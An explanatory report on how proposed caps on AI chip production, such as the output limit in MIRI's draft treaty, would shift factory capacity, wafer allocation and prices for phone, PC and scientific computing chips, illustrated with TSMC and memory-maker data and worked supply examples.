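# How Caps on AI Chip Production Would Affect Consumer, Industrial and Scientific Computing

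## What would a cap on AI chip production limit, and what else do the same factories make?

A cap on AI chip production would limit how many AI chips the world's factories may make in a given period. An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU, built mainly to train or run AI models in data centres. Advocates of a cap fear that AI systems more capable than people could escape human control or set off wars. They propose limiting chips because training the largest models takes many thousands of them and very few companies can make them. No country has adopted a cap, and the political climate is unfavourable. In September 2026, after the AI industry had proposed a slower pace for the most advanced models, US President Donald Trump rejected the idea and said America must stay ahead of China, as Hsiao reported in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed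 in a weekend* (2026).

AI accelerators share factories, memory and assembly lines with phones, PCs, graphics cards and supercomputers. A cap on accelerator production could therefore raise or lower the price of ordinary goods, depending on where in the production chain it applied. Nobody has observed such a cap, so any account of its effects must be inferred from how the plants work and from past shortages.

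### From wafer to server

An accelerator starts as part of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon on which a plant makes many chips at once. Plants that make advanced processors and memory all use wafers 300 mm across, according to the OECD. Machines print the circuits layer by layer in clean rooms, because a speck of dust can ruin a chip. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. The chipmaker then cuts the finished wafer into dies, small rectangles that each hold one circuit.

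Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing processes in nanometres. The number no longer matches the size of any part of the chip, but a smaller number still means a newer process that fits more circuitry into the same area. The newest generations are called the leading edge. Older ones, called mature processes, produce most of the chips in cars and industrial machines.

TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs, produces roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, by the estimate in *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security. TSMC makes the dies inside AI accelerators on its 3 nm and 5 nm manufacturing processes, according to *AI chip components documentation* from the research group Epoch AI. It uses the same processes to make chips for smartphones and PCs, central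 processors for ordinary servers, and networking chips.

AI chips still use a minority of leading-edge wafer capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took only about 11 percent of it in 2024 and 2025, though their share has probably risen since. CNAS reports that production of AI computing power more than triples each year, and that utilisation of TSMC's 3 nm lines rose from about 70 percent in early 2025 to around 100 percent by the end of the year, partly because the company put off maintenance.

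The processor die in an AI accelerator needs fast memory beside it, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM is a kind of DRAM, the working memory of phones, PCs, cars and servers. Its dies are stacked so that data can move in and out much faster. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron dominate production of both HBM and standard DRAM. Nearly all HBM goes into AI accelerators, but it is made on wafers that could have become laptop or phone memory. HBM also takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as standard DRAM, according to CNAS. Epoch AI estimates that by late 2025 memory made up 63 percent of spending on AI chip components, compared with 13 to 14 percent for processor dies.

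Advanced packaging joins the processor dies and the HBM stacks into one unit. Nearly every major AI chip uses TSMC's version, chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS). Phones and PCs use very little of this capacity. According to Epoch AI, the four designers took over 90 percent of CoWoS capacity in 2025, and over 90 percent of HBM by value. A packaging shortage can limit accelerator production while phone production continues. According to CNAS, a lack of CoWoS capacity reportedly led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 output from four million AI chips to three million.

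Last, manufacturers test the packaged chips and mount them in servers. Foxconn and Wistron, two of Nvidia's suppliers, were building production lines for AI servers in Texas in 2025, according to TrendForce's *Trump’s Action Plan Drives U.S. AI Effort* (2025). Foxconn also assembles phones. Besides accelerators, each server needs central processors, networking chips, and the same ordinary DRAM and flash storage that phone and PC makers buy. AI servers therefore draw on the consumer supply chain for these parts as well as for their HBM.

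### Output caps and input caps

A production cap can apply to outputs or inputs. An output cap limits the number of finished AI chips but leaves factories free to make other products. An input cap limits wafers, HBM or packaging, regardless of which products they are used for.

The effect on other products depends on whether the cap limits the output of AI chips or the input of wafers. Suppose a hypothetical plant processes 100 leading-edge wafers a month, 12 for AI accelerators and 88 for phones, PCs and everything else, which is close to the proportions of 2025. An output cap that halves the number of AI chips frees six wafers for other products. An input cap that cuts the plant's total by six wafers leaves 94, but doesn't determine who gets them. If AI companies outbid everyone else, they keep their 12 wafers and make as many AI chips as before, while phones, PCs and other products get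 82 wafers instead of 88.

According to CNAS, AI companies have increased their share of advanced wafers by outbidding smartphone makers for production slots. This does not always work, because TSMC also reserves capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple, even at lower prices. In practice, the two groups would share the loss from an input cap.

The effects also depend heavily on which input the rule limits. AI chips use nearly all HBM and CoWoS packaging, so a limit on either would act much like a cap on AI chip output. Most leading-edge wafers go into other products, so a limit on wafers would affect those products too. A limit on EUV machines would do the same, but more slowly, because it would restrict future plants before existing ones.

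### What the proposals would limit

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight plans for international control of AI and found a production cap in only two. Tracking, in which inspectors follow each new chip from the plant to a known data centre, is more common.

One of the two is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that campaigns to prevent superhuman AI until people know how to make it safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the production rules in Article VI. Inspectors would monitor the making of HBM and processor dies, then testing, packaging and assembly, until every new AI chip was in a declared facility. Any plant they could not track would have to stop making AI chips. The cap is in paragraph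 7, under which an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, "may impose limits on total annual production of AI chips". The limits should leave room for replacing old chips and for "modest expansion for approved applications". The same article restricts trade in ordinary advanced chips with outside countries, and other articles restrict unmonitored clusters above a small size and research into chip fabrication.

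The draft gives no number, but a rough calculation from crude assumptions suggests that a limit near replacement level would be a deep cut from present production, even with some "modest expansion" added. If output of AI computing power has tripled every year, in line with the growth that CNAS reports, and a chip lasts four years (Scher and colleagues write only of "a few years"), all the chips in service amount to about one and a half times last year's output. Replacing them evenly over four years would take a little over a third of last year's output annually. If the council allowed a new chip only when an old one wore out, the first year's allowance would be about 4 percent of last year's output, because so few of the chips in service are that old.

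The cap is also not well suited to its stated purpose, which is to stop countries from accumulating spare production capacity. MIRI worries about "breakout", in which a country leaves the agreement and builds dangerous AI before others can react. An output cap would leave the leading-edge plants in place, and a line that had switched from accelerators to phone processors could switch back. The draft partly addresses this by requiring the council's consent for transfers of equipment for making AI chips. A council that took breakout seriously might still want to limit the plants themselves, which would be a cap on inputs.

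Any output cap needs a unit, and paragraph 7 does not settle on one. Elsewhere Scher and colleagues measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the speed of one Nvidia H100: 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. They tie this to total processing performance (TPP), the score that US export controls use:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions, and the factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately. For the H100, the result is 989 × 16, or 15,824. A cap in H100-equivalents would count a chip with twice the H100's speed as two units. A cap on the number of chips would count it as one, which would give designers a strong reason to make each chip larger and give it more HBM. The number of chips could then stay flat while demand for memory wafers kept rising.

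*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) makes the other proposal with a cap, which it calls a "Compute Pause Button". Governments would first agree on what counts as a high-performance AI chip, by computing density, memory bandwidth or benchmark scores. Countries or blocs would then cap output by dividing production quotas among their own manufacturers, and a company would need a licence to produce above a set threshold. Inspectors would compare digital records of each batch of wafers with what the factory made and shipped. Regulators would also track EUV machines and the equipment for HBM and CoWoS, but only to catch secret production, without capping the amount of equipment.

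They take two existing systems as models, OPEC's oil quotas and the US Drug Enforcement Administration's annual quotas for controlled medicines, which rest on forecasts of legitimate use. The medicine quotas are the closer parallel, because they also require officials to estimate how much harmless users need. Those users do not always get enough. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay in favour of regulating chip factories in much the same way, lists "occasional crippling shortages" among the burdens that the drug rules place on doctors and patients.

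Some advocates would stop AI chip production altogether. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) outlines a worldwide moratorium on new AI hardware and includes both kinds of cap among its ways to control manufacturing. Inspectors could limit a plant to a maximum number of chips or to authorised designs, which would allow it to keep making phone processors. Alternatively, governments could shut the plant down, ending all its production, and confirm the closure from satellite images and electricity use. Another plan, from early 2026, would end the production and sale of new accelerators for data-centre training clusters, partly through export controls on EUV machines. The plan targets only AI chips, but these controls would also affect the phone and PC processors that depend on the same machines.

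Even careful writers can blur the difference between a cap on AI chips and a cap on everything a plant makes. Under MIRI's Article VI, an untracked plant must stop making AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten summarise the rule as a halt to production at any plant that inspectors cannot track. Their paper deals only with AI accelerators, so they probably mean only AI chips, but read literally, their summary would also stop production of phone chips at those plants.

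A few texts discuss limits on consumer devices themselves. Barnett and colleagues list restrictions on sales of PCs and gaming graphics cards as a possible tool, but hope that consumer machines could stay exempt. Under Plan A, which the Astral Codex Ten essay defends, governments would leave phones and laptops alone unless production seemed on course to reach about twice its current level. They might then sell or trade a fixed number of production permits, or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they couldn't be used to train AI.

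### How far would the effects spread?

Scher and colleagues at MIRI write that monitoring AI chip production "would have relatively small spillover effects". They acknowledge that some of the same processes also make smartphone chips. But they argue that an inspector could easily tell the products apart, because current AI chips have large amounts of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, the main arithmetic of AI.

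This is plausible for monitoring, since counting accelerators as they leave a plant need not slow down production of phone processors on the next line. But being able to recognise an AI chip does not tell inspectors what TSMC would do with lines left idle by a tight cap, or what memory makers would charge after losing their largest source of growth. The draft does not estimate either effect.

Recognising AI chips is harder than that passage implies. In their notes on definitions, Scher and colleagues concede that "there isn't a bright line that distinguishes AI chips from non-AI chips". Their definition may even include hardware designed for other purposes that someone could effectively repurpose. Their approach avoids this problem by regulating a cluster's total computing capacity, which an inspector can add up in a data centre. A production limit can't avoid it, because someone has to decide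 whether each chip counts against the quota.

*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* is a page on the If Anyone Builds It site, the companion to a 2025 book that makes the same case as MIRI. It goes further than the draft treaty by claiming that not only monitoring but also preventing the fabrication of specialised AI chips "need not have much effect on consumer hardware". The plants would keep running, and governments would check that they made only other chips. This is an output cap set at zero. For such a cap, the claim is reasonable in the short run because the plants would have more room for consumer products, but it would not hold if governments enforced the stop by closing plants.

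The early-2026 plan for a halt is much less optimistic. It concedes that data-centre chips also serve scientific computing, weather modelling, medical imaging and finance, that a halt would disrupt all of these, and that the economic cost would run to trillions of dollars. That figure is not based on an itemised estimate, and it seems to cover the whole economic shock, including a fall in share prices and a likely recession. The plan argues that a halt would be worth the cost and points out that existing machines would keep running.

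The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because they mostly concern different people. *If Anyone Builds It* is about buyers of phones and laptops, who do not use accelerators, while the advocate of the halt is concerned with laboratories and hospitals, some of which do. The companion site also mentions physics and weather simulation, but treats them as a small part of demand because Nvidia's recent revenue growth, which the site attributes almost entirely to AI, is far larger than the company's earlier revenue. This is fair evidence that most accelerators are used for AI, but it does not measure what a weather service would lose if it could not replace the few it has.

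## When would a cap free factory capacity for other products, and when would it take capacity away?

An output cap frees factory capacity if the plant stays open and can make something else that people will buy. An input cap removes capacity, and other buyers lose most when AI companies outbid them for what is left. The evidence is indirect and comes from economic theory, how chipmakers reallocated capacity in 2026, and studies of quotas in other industries, mostly fishing.

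### A plant with 100 units of capacity

Imagine a plant that can process 100 units of work a month and runs full. AI accelerators take 40 units and civilian products take 60. The AI share is higher than the real one for leading-edge wafers in 2025, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. Four groups of buyers want the capacity:

| Buyers | Units wanted | Most they would pay per unit |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 40 | $26,000 |
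| Makers of expensive phones and PCs | 40 | $14,000 |
| Makers of cheap phones | 20 | $12,000 |
| Makers of the very cheapest devices | 20 | $9,000 |

The plant charges the highest price at which it can sell everything. With 100 units to sell, that price is $12,000, and the last group gets nothing.

Under an output cap of 20 AI units, the plant has 80 units for civilian products, a third more than before. To fill them, it has to cut its price to civilian buyers by a quarter, to $9,000, which brings in the makers of the cheapest devices. Phones would get cheaper by much less. If the plant's work makes up a tenth of the cost of a phone, the price cut lowers that cost by 2.5 percent. Accelerators would become more expensive, because AI companies would compete for half as many.

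In practice, firms under quotas do seem to turn to uncapped products. In *Output Regulation of Multiproduct Firms*, Jensen, Asche and Gordon used data from individual firms in a harvesting industry with quotas, and found that a firm without enough quota would harvest more of the products the quotas didn't cover.

Now suppose governments instead shut 20 units of capacity and do not restrict what the other 80 make. AI companies and the makers of expensive phones and PCs want 80 units between them, so the plant raises its price to $14,000 and sells only to them. AI companies still get all 40 of their units, so the cap does not reduce AI production. Cheap phones disappear from the market, and civilian buyers get 40 units, a third less than before, and pay a sixth more for each.

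The result changes if AI companies value some of their units less. Suppose they would pay $26,000 each for 20 units but only $10,000 each for the other 20, which go to less profitable projects. The price before the cap is then $10,000. When 20 units of capacity close, the less profitable AI projects drop out and civilian buyers keep all 60 of their units, but the plant can now charge them $12,000 each.

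Governments could also do both, closing 20 units and limiting AI to 20. Civilian buyers would then keep 60 units at $12,000, as before. Real combinations would be harder to predict. *Firm behavior under quantity controls* (Squires, 2016) offers a general framework for firms that make several products and face several limits on inputs and outputs at once.

The disappearance of the cheap phones has a parallel in environmental policy. Like an input cap, an emissions cap limits something that production uses up without restricting which products a factory may make. De Simone, Naaraayanan and Sachdeva (2024) found in *Opening the Brown Box* that manufacturers under such caps protected their profits by making more of their higher-margin products. Across the economy, product variety fell and markups rose. The parallel is loose because those manufacturers could also buy electricity instead of generating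 it, whereas chipmakers would have no similar way around a worldwide limit on wafers.

### Do chipmakers sell to the highest bidder?

Memory makers come fairly close. In late 2025 TrendForce (2025) reported that HBM3e, then the main type of HBM, had been selling for four to five times as much as DDR5, the standard DRAM in new servers and PCs. It expected the ratio to fall to between one and two by the end of 2026. HBM takes so many more wafers per gigabyte that a wafer of ordinary memory brings in more money once HBM's price falls below about three times that of DDR5.

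Production plans changed accordingly. By June 2026 SK Hynix was reportedly slowing some of its conversions to HBM4, the next generation, and paying more attention to ordinary DRAM (Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix reportedly eases HBM4 push as commodity DRAM margins surge*). Memory makers therefore do not always put AI accelerators first. But much of the demand for ordinary DRAM also came from AI. TrendForce traced the DDR5 shortage to cloud companies that were stocking up as they installed more AI servers than expected. Capacity moved out of HBM may therefore go to making other memory for the same data centres rather than memory for laptops.

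TSMC works less like an auction. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), its chief executive, C.C. Wei, ruled out sudden price rises to four or five times the current level, which he said customers could not survive. A company that charges less than its buyers would pay has to ration its capacity in some other way. Wei said TSMC judges for itself how much customers need, and checks the progress of AI data centres to make sure its chips will not sit in storage. After an input cap, a supplier like this might cut every customer's allocation by a fifth, which in the example would leave AI companies with 32 units and civilian buyers with 48.

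### Capacity that moves slowly or not at all

A plant cannot always switch freed capacity to other products at once. Segerson and Squires, in *Capacity Utilization Under Regulatory Constraints*, studied 14 trawlers that fished off northern California and southern Oregon in 1984. The boats could do little to change their mix of fish in the short run, mostly because crews cannot choose what is in the water. A chip plant should adapt more easily because it chooses what it makes.

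A factory can switch most easily between products made on the same process, such as phone processors and accelerator dies on TSMC's 3 nm lines. It only has to start wafers with a different design, although the finished chips come out months later. TSMC can also move capacity between process generations. It is converting 5 nm tools to 3 nm work in Taiwan and shares capacity among its 7, 5 and 3 nm processes.

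The customer also needs a design that suits the process. Wei says a customer needs about five years to choose a manufacturing technology, test it and reach volume production. A phone company whose processor is already in production could order more wafers quickly, but a company that uses an older process could not use the freed capacity for years.

New plants also take time. TSMC announced another 3 nm plant in October 2026 and plans volume production there in the first half of 2028, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese report on its earnings call. So for the first year or two, a cap would mostly redistribute existing capacity.

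Some conversions involve moving machines. By the end of July 2026, Samsung had closed an old plant at Hwaseong, South Korea, that made NAND flash, the memory used for storage, and had moved the equipment out. It was expanding DRAM production at the site and expected its capacity for general-purpose DRAM to rise about 15 percent by the end of the year (Chen 2026, *Samsung boosts Hwaseong DRAM capacity as it converts older NAND lines*). A conversion on this scale takes months, even when memory prices give the owner a strong reason to hurry.

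Packaging equipment can move between phones and AI too. Samsung's Cheonan plant is gradually moving equipment from packaging Exynos phone processors to HBM, according to Tsai (2026), in *Samsung's Cheonan plant reallocates packaging capacity from Exynos to HBM*. An output cap might persuade Samsung to move it back, though nobody has yet had a reason to try. Production that HBM displaces can also continue elsewhere. Samsung has reportedly passed some assembly of conventional memory modules to partners in Vietnam and India (Hsiao, 2026, *Samsung reportedly pushes conventional memory modules to partners in Vietnam and India*).

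Other capacity, such as some packaging lines, has few uses outside AI. Wei said in July that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. If a packaging shortage already limits AI production to 20 units, an output cap of 20 changes nothing. If the cap is lower, some packaging lines fall idle. In the example, if 8 of the 20 freed units are equipment that only AI chips need, civilian buyers get 72 units instead of 80.

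### Contracts and idle lines

Long-term contracts protect whoever holds them. Suppose phone and PC makers have contracts for 50 of their 60 units when governments close 20 units of the plant. The plant must still supply those 50, whatever AI companies offer, so AI companies can get at most 30. Contracts can also protect AI companies. In July 2026 Samsung and SK Hynix were reportedly steering their flexible DRAM capacity to server DDR5 and other conventional memory, but they kept up the HBM volumes they had already promised (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix prioritize DDR5 as margins near HBM levels*). An output cap would presumably override contracts for AI chips, since a supplier cannot deliver what the law forbids it to make.

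Contracts delay price changes as well. Wccftech's *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms* (2026), which draws on TrendForce, reports that suppliers set memory contract prices a year at a time, so HBM prices could not keep up with the market in 2026 and HBM became less profitable than some DRAM modules. The same delay would apply to price cuts. Borecraft's *DRAM capacity and equipment spending trends*, a post on a specialist blog, mentions two-year memory agreements that run through 2028. A phone maker that had signed one at a fixed price might not get the full benefit of an output cap until the agreement expired.

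A producer may also prefer to leave freed lines idle. In the example, selling 60 civilian units at $12,000 or 80 at $9,000 brings in the same $720,000. A monopolist would not make the extra 20 units, because they would add material costs but no revenue. If several companies compete, each has a reason to fill its lines, because it earns $9,000 on every extra unit while most of the revenue lost to the lower price is its rivals'. Because so few companies make DRAM and leading-edge chips, some lines could stay idle.

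There is little evidence that chipmakers would hold back production. A Borecraft post describes memory makers as choosing margin over volume, but it is about their move from ordinary memory to HBM, not about leaving lines idle. Chipmakers do have large profits to protect, though. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 67.7 percent at Wei's company in the second quarter of 2026, and Wei said he was jealous of a memory company's 86 percent.

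Producers might also build less capacity over time. Segerson and Squires calculated that even a quota 10 percent below the usual catch of Dover sole could give trawler owners a strong reason to disinvest.

### AI demand that moves to uncapped chips

An output cap limits the supply of AI chips but not the demand for computing power, so some of that demand would move to products outside the cap, such as gaming graphics cards and server processors. If these need twice as much factory capacity as accelerators to do the same AI work, an AI company that would pay $26,000 for a unit of accelerator capacity would pay $13,000 for a unit of gaming-card capacity, which is more than the makers of cheap phones can offer. To replace the 20 units they lost to the cap, AI companies would buy 40 of the 80 units the cap left for other products. The other 40 would go to the makers of expensive phones and PCs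 at $13,000 each, leaving civilian buyers worse off than with no cap.

This depends heavily on how poorly the uncapped chips perform. If they needed three times as much capacity as accelerators to do the same work, AI companies would pay only about $8,700 a unit, and civilian buyers would outbid them for all 80 units.

AI demand already includes memory designed for graphics cards. TrendForce's *AI Reportedly to Consume 20% of Global DRAM Wafer Capacity in 2026* (2025) reports a forecast from the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times that AI would take the equivalent of nearly 20 percent of the world's DRAM supply in 2026. The forecast counts the wafers used for both HBM and GDDR7, the memory in recent gaming cards.

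The effect on server processors is harder to predict. Wei told analysts that AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, are making central processors important again in AI data centres. Most of these processors work alongside accelerators, so a data centre that gets fewer accelerators may need fewer processors too. In that case, an output cap would also free some of the capacity used to make processors. Demand for processors would rise only to the extent that they could take over the accelerators' work.

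A cap on the number of chips would also leave designers free to make each one larger. Segerson and Squires note a similar possibility for any quota on a class of products. If designers doubled the silicon in each AI chip, AI chips would still use 40 units of capacity and civilian buyers would gain nothing.

The rest of an agreement could limit this substitution. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues at MIRI prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP, somewhat less than was used to train leading models in 2025, which would remove part of the demand for chips. It also requires monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of H100s in 2025) whose chips could train or run AI, regardless of what their makers call them. A company could still order uncapped chips for a monitored data centre and use them to run existing models.

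### Rules on monitoring and trade

An agreement can affect ordinary chips even if it doesn't change production capacity. Article VI of MIRI's draft would do so through inspections and trade rules.

The inspections would extend to plants that might make AI chips, which could include any plant with a leading-edge process. If a monitored plant switched to other products, the treaty's technical body would oversee the change, and monitoring would end only once that body was satisfied. This could slow the switch to phone and PC chips that an output cap is supposed to allow.

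The trade rules cover "advanced" chips, which Scher and colleagues define as those made on a 28 nm process or newer. These include the latest phone processors and chips several generations older. Treaty members could sell advanced non-AI chips to each other without restriction, but would need the technical body's authorisation to sell them to anyone else. Under the draft, that body would presume refusal for AI chip sales to non-members. The draft sets no such presumption for non-AI chips, so the effect would depend on how readily officials gave permission.

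Suppose 10 of the plant's 60 civilian units had been going to buyers outside the treaty, and the technical body refuses all of those sales. The plant offers the 10 units to members instead and has to cut its price to $9,000 to find new buyers. The outsiders lose their chips although the world's capacity has not changed. They might still be able to buy finished phones, since the paragraph mentions chips and chipmaking equipment but not finished goods. A phone factory in a non-member country would be worse off, because it needs to import the processors.

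How many people this would affect depends on which countries join. Scher and colleagues present access to chips as a reason to join, and they expect nearly every country to do so eventually. Taiwan is a special case because most leading-edge plants are there. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound without signing, as it has done with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Otherwise, it would count as an outsider, and members would need authorisation to send it advanced chips or the machines that make them.

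Trade in chipmaking machines would be a problem even between members. The draft lets members trade equipment for ordinary advanced chips freely but restricts trade in equipment for AI chips, and EUV machines are used to make both. If the stricter rule applied to EUV machines, a company could need approval from both the United States and China to import one, even to make more phone chips.

### When prices should fall, rise or stay put

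An output cap should lower prices for civilian products if it holds AI chip production below what it would otherwise have been and the freed lines can make products that are in short supply. Producers must also compete to fill those lines, and uncapped chips must be bad enough at AI work that AI companies don't buy them instead. Prices should fall more for products in which the scarce part makes up more of the cost.

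An input cap should raise prices whenever it closes capacity that AI companies and civilian buyers both use. Even if civilian buyers kept their full share, they would have to outbid AI companies for it. Prices would rise most if AI companies had more to spend than phone and PC makers and few civilian buyers held long-term contracts. An output cap could also raise prices if gaming cards or server processors were good enough substitutes for the capped chips. In countries outside the agreement, trade rules could raise prices even without a cap.

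Prices should stay roughly the same if a bottleneck such as packaging already limits AI chip production more than the cap would, if the freed equipment has no other use, or if governments close as much capacity as the cap frees. Fixed-price contracts would also keep prices steady until they expired.

All these changes are relative to a world without the cap, where AI's share of factory capacity would probably have kept growing. Suppose the plant expands to 110 units next year and, without a cap, AI companies would take 60. Civilian buyers would get 50, fewer than they have now. An output cap that froze AI production at 40 would leave them 70.

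## Would phone and PC processors gain or lose wafers?

Phone and PC makers would probably gain wafers under an output cap and lose them under a cap on wafers. In 2026 the effect would be largest on TSMC's 3 nm lines, which now make the newest AI accelerators and many of the best phone and PC processors. Demand for phones is already weak, which would make the extra wafers from an output cap less valuable.

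### Who gets the wafers in 2026

TSMC does not publish how many wafers each customer buys, but it reports revenue by product type and by manufacturing process. In the table below, the 2025 figures come from TSMC (2025) and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC posts record quarter results*. The 2026 figures come from TSMC's second-quarter earnings call and 张's report on the third-quarter call.

| | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
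|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $33.1 billion | $40.2 billion | $46.7 billion |
| High-performance computing, share of revenue | 57% | 66% | 68% |
| Smartphones, share of revenue | 30% | 22% | 21% |
| 2 nm, share of wafer revenue | 0% | 3% | 8% |
| 3 nm, share of wafer revenue | 23% | 30% | 33% |
| 5 nm, share of wafer revenue | 37% | 33% | 28% |

Smartphones' share of TSMC's revenue fell by almost a third in a year, but total revenue grew so fast that phone chip revenue only slipped from about $9.9 billion in the first year's third quarter to $9.8 billion in the second's. Wafer prices rose over the same period, so phone companies probably got somewhat fewer wafers.

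High-performance computing is a wider category than AI. It includes Apple's Mac processors, for example, according to the chip-industry newsletter Culpium (*Apple is Fighting for TSMC Capacity as Nvidia Takes Center Stage*, 2026). The whole category brought in 58 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2025, according to a study from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues, *Apple-TSMC*, 2026), and AI accelerators alone brought in a high-teens percentage (TSMC, 2026).

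*The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), another SemiAnalysis study, forecast that AI would take just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026. Most of the rest would go to phone processors (437,000 wafers) and central processors outside AI data centres. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) put second-quarter capacity at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month, or about 2 million a year. Together, these figures imply that AI gets roughly 1.2 million 3 nm wafers a year, phones a little over a fifth of the total, and PCs and other products slightly less than phones.

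The 60 percent figure is far above Epoch AI's estimate of about 12 percent for 2025. Epoch AI counts only accelerators and combines the 3 nm and 5 nm processes. Chiam and colleagues look at 3 nm alone and include the central processors and networking chips that AI data centres need. The figures also cover different years, and most accelerators still used 5 nm in 2025.

### Which chips use the same process

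A cap frees capacity for phone and PC chips only where AI chips are made on the same process. The table draws mainly on Epoch AI and on Chiam and colleagues. It groups 4 nm chips with 5 nm chips, as TSMC does in its accounts, according to heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble*.

| Process | AI accelerators | Phone processors | PC processors |
|---|---|---|---|
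| 5 nm | Nvidia H100 and Blackwell, AMD MI300, Google TPU v6, Amazon Trainium2 | Older models | Older models |
| 3 nm | Nvidia Rubin, AMD MI350X, Google TPU v7 and v8, Amazon Trainium3 | Apple A17 to A19, Qualcomm Snapdragon 8 Elite, MediaTek Dimensity | Apple M3 to M5, Intel Lunar Lake and Arrow Lake |
| 2 nm | Main computing dies of AMD's MI400 | Apple's newest chips, Samsung Exynos 2600 | Intel Panther Lake |

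Samsung makes the Exynos 2600 and Intel makes Panther Lake, each in its own plants. Both chips reached the market in early 2026, before any 2 nm product from TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). A cap that freed production lines at TSMC would do little directly for either chip.

Until 2025, AI chips overlapped less with phone and PC processors because they were usually made on processes a generation or two behind Apple's. Then all the main accelerator families began moving to 3 nm at about the same time. Phones are now moving to 2 nm, partly because 3 nm wafers are scarce. Chiam and colleagues expect AI to take 86 percent of 3 nm output in 2027.

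The overlap between the processes used for phone and data-centre chips will keep shifting. Kundojjala and colleagues expect Apple to take 48 percent of TSMC's 2 nm output. That output includes the 1.6 nm version, which TSMC designed for data-centre chips and which phones will skip. They expect Apple's share to recover to 67 percent on the 1.4 nm process, which suits both phones and data centres and should reach volume production in 2028.

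An output cap that began in 2027 would therefore free mostly 3 nm wafers. The most expensive new phones would have little direct use for these, but PC processors and phone chips that remain on 3 nm could use them. Makers of cheaper phones could also gain indirectly, because with fewer AI orders TSMC would have less reason to keep converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm work.

### How many phone processors could replace an accelerator?

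Accelerator dies are much larger than phone processors, so a small number of accelerators uses a surprising amount of wafer capacity. A common approximation for the number of whole dies on a wafer is:

dies per wafer ≈ π × (d / 2)² / A − π × d / √(2A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by A, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 64 dies of 800 square millimetres, or about 640 dies of 100 square millimetres.

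Some of those dies will not work. A simple model assumes that defects fall at random, so the share of dies without a defect is:

yield = e^(−D × A)

D is the number of defects per unit of area. Kundojjala and colleagues put the yield of TSMC's 3 nm process above 80 percent for a 150 square millimetre die, which corresponds to at most 0.15 defects per square centimetre. At that rate, the larger die does much worse:

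| | Accelerator die, 800 mm² | Phone processor, 100 mm² |
|---|---|---|
| Whole dies per wafer | 64 | 640 |
| Dies without a defect | 30% | 86% |
| Good dies per wafer | about 19.5 | about 550 |

If each accelerator needs one flawless die, 100,000 accelerators take about 5,100 wafers. The same wafers could make about 2.8 million phone processors.

AI chip designers can sell dies with some defects because they include spare circuits and switch off damaged ones. Nvidia, for example, sells the H100 with 132 of its 144 processing blocks enabled. If 80 percent of accelerator dies were good enough to sell, 100,000 accelerators would need only about 1,950 wafers, enough to make 1.1 million phone processors.

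But many new accelerators contain more than one large die. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a quarter of the wafers for phones, about 109,000, could instead be used to make roughly 0.7 million Rubin processors or 1.5 million TPU v7s. By that estimate, 100,000 Rubins use as much wafer capacity as 8.6 million phone processors, and 100,000 TPU v7s use as much as 4 million. The capacity freed by a cap on the number of accelerators would therefore depend heavily on which models companies stopped making.

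The price of a wafer adds little to the price of a phone. Kundojjala and colleagues assume that a wafer made on a comparable Intel process costs $18,000. With 550 good dies on the wafer, each phone processor costs about $33 to manufacture, before packaging and testing. A 15 percent rise in the wafer price would add about $5. A shortage of wafers would therefore hurt makers of expensive phones much more than a higher wafer price would.

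### Have AI companies outbid phone and PC makers?

The best evidence for this comes from Apple. Culpium reported that in August 2025 C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told Apple's managers to expect the largest price rise in years. Culpium's sources also said that Apple, which once dominated TSMC's customer list, now had to fight for capacity. TechNode reported in June 2026 that TSMC was planning another rise, of up to 15 percent, for 3 nm wafers in the second half of the year.

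In July 2026, Apple expected its supply problems with iPhones, Macs and iPads to get worse that quarter (iClarified, *Apple Details Supply Constraints, Memory Costs, and Siri AI Plans*, 2026). In November, the company said the main constraint had been leading-edge capacity for its own processors, and that this constraint was easing as more products moved to 2 nm (Chen, *Apple says 2nm transition is easing its advanced-node chip constraints*, 2026). This suggests Apple was short of 3 nm wafers just as AI companies were moving to that process.

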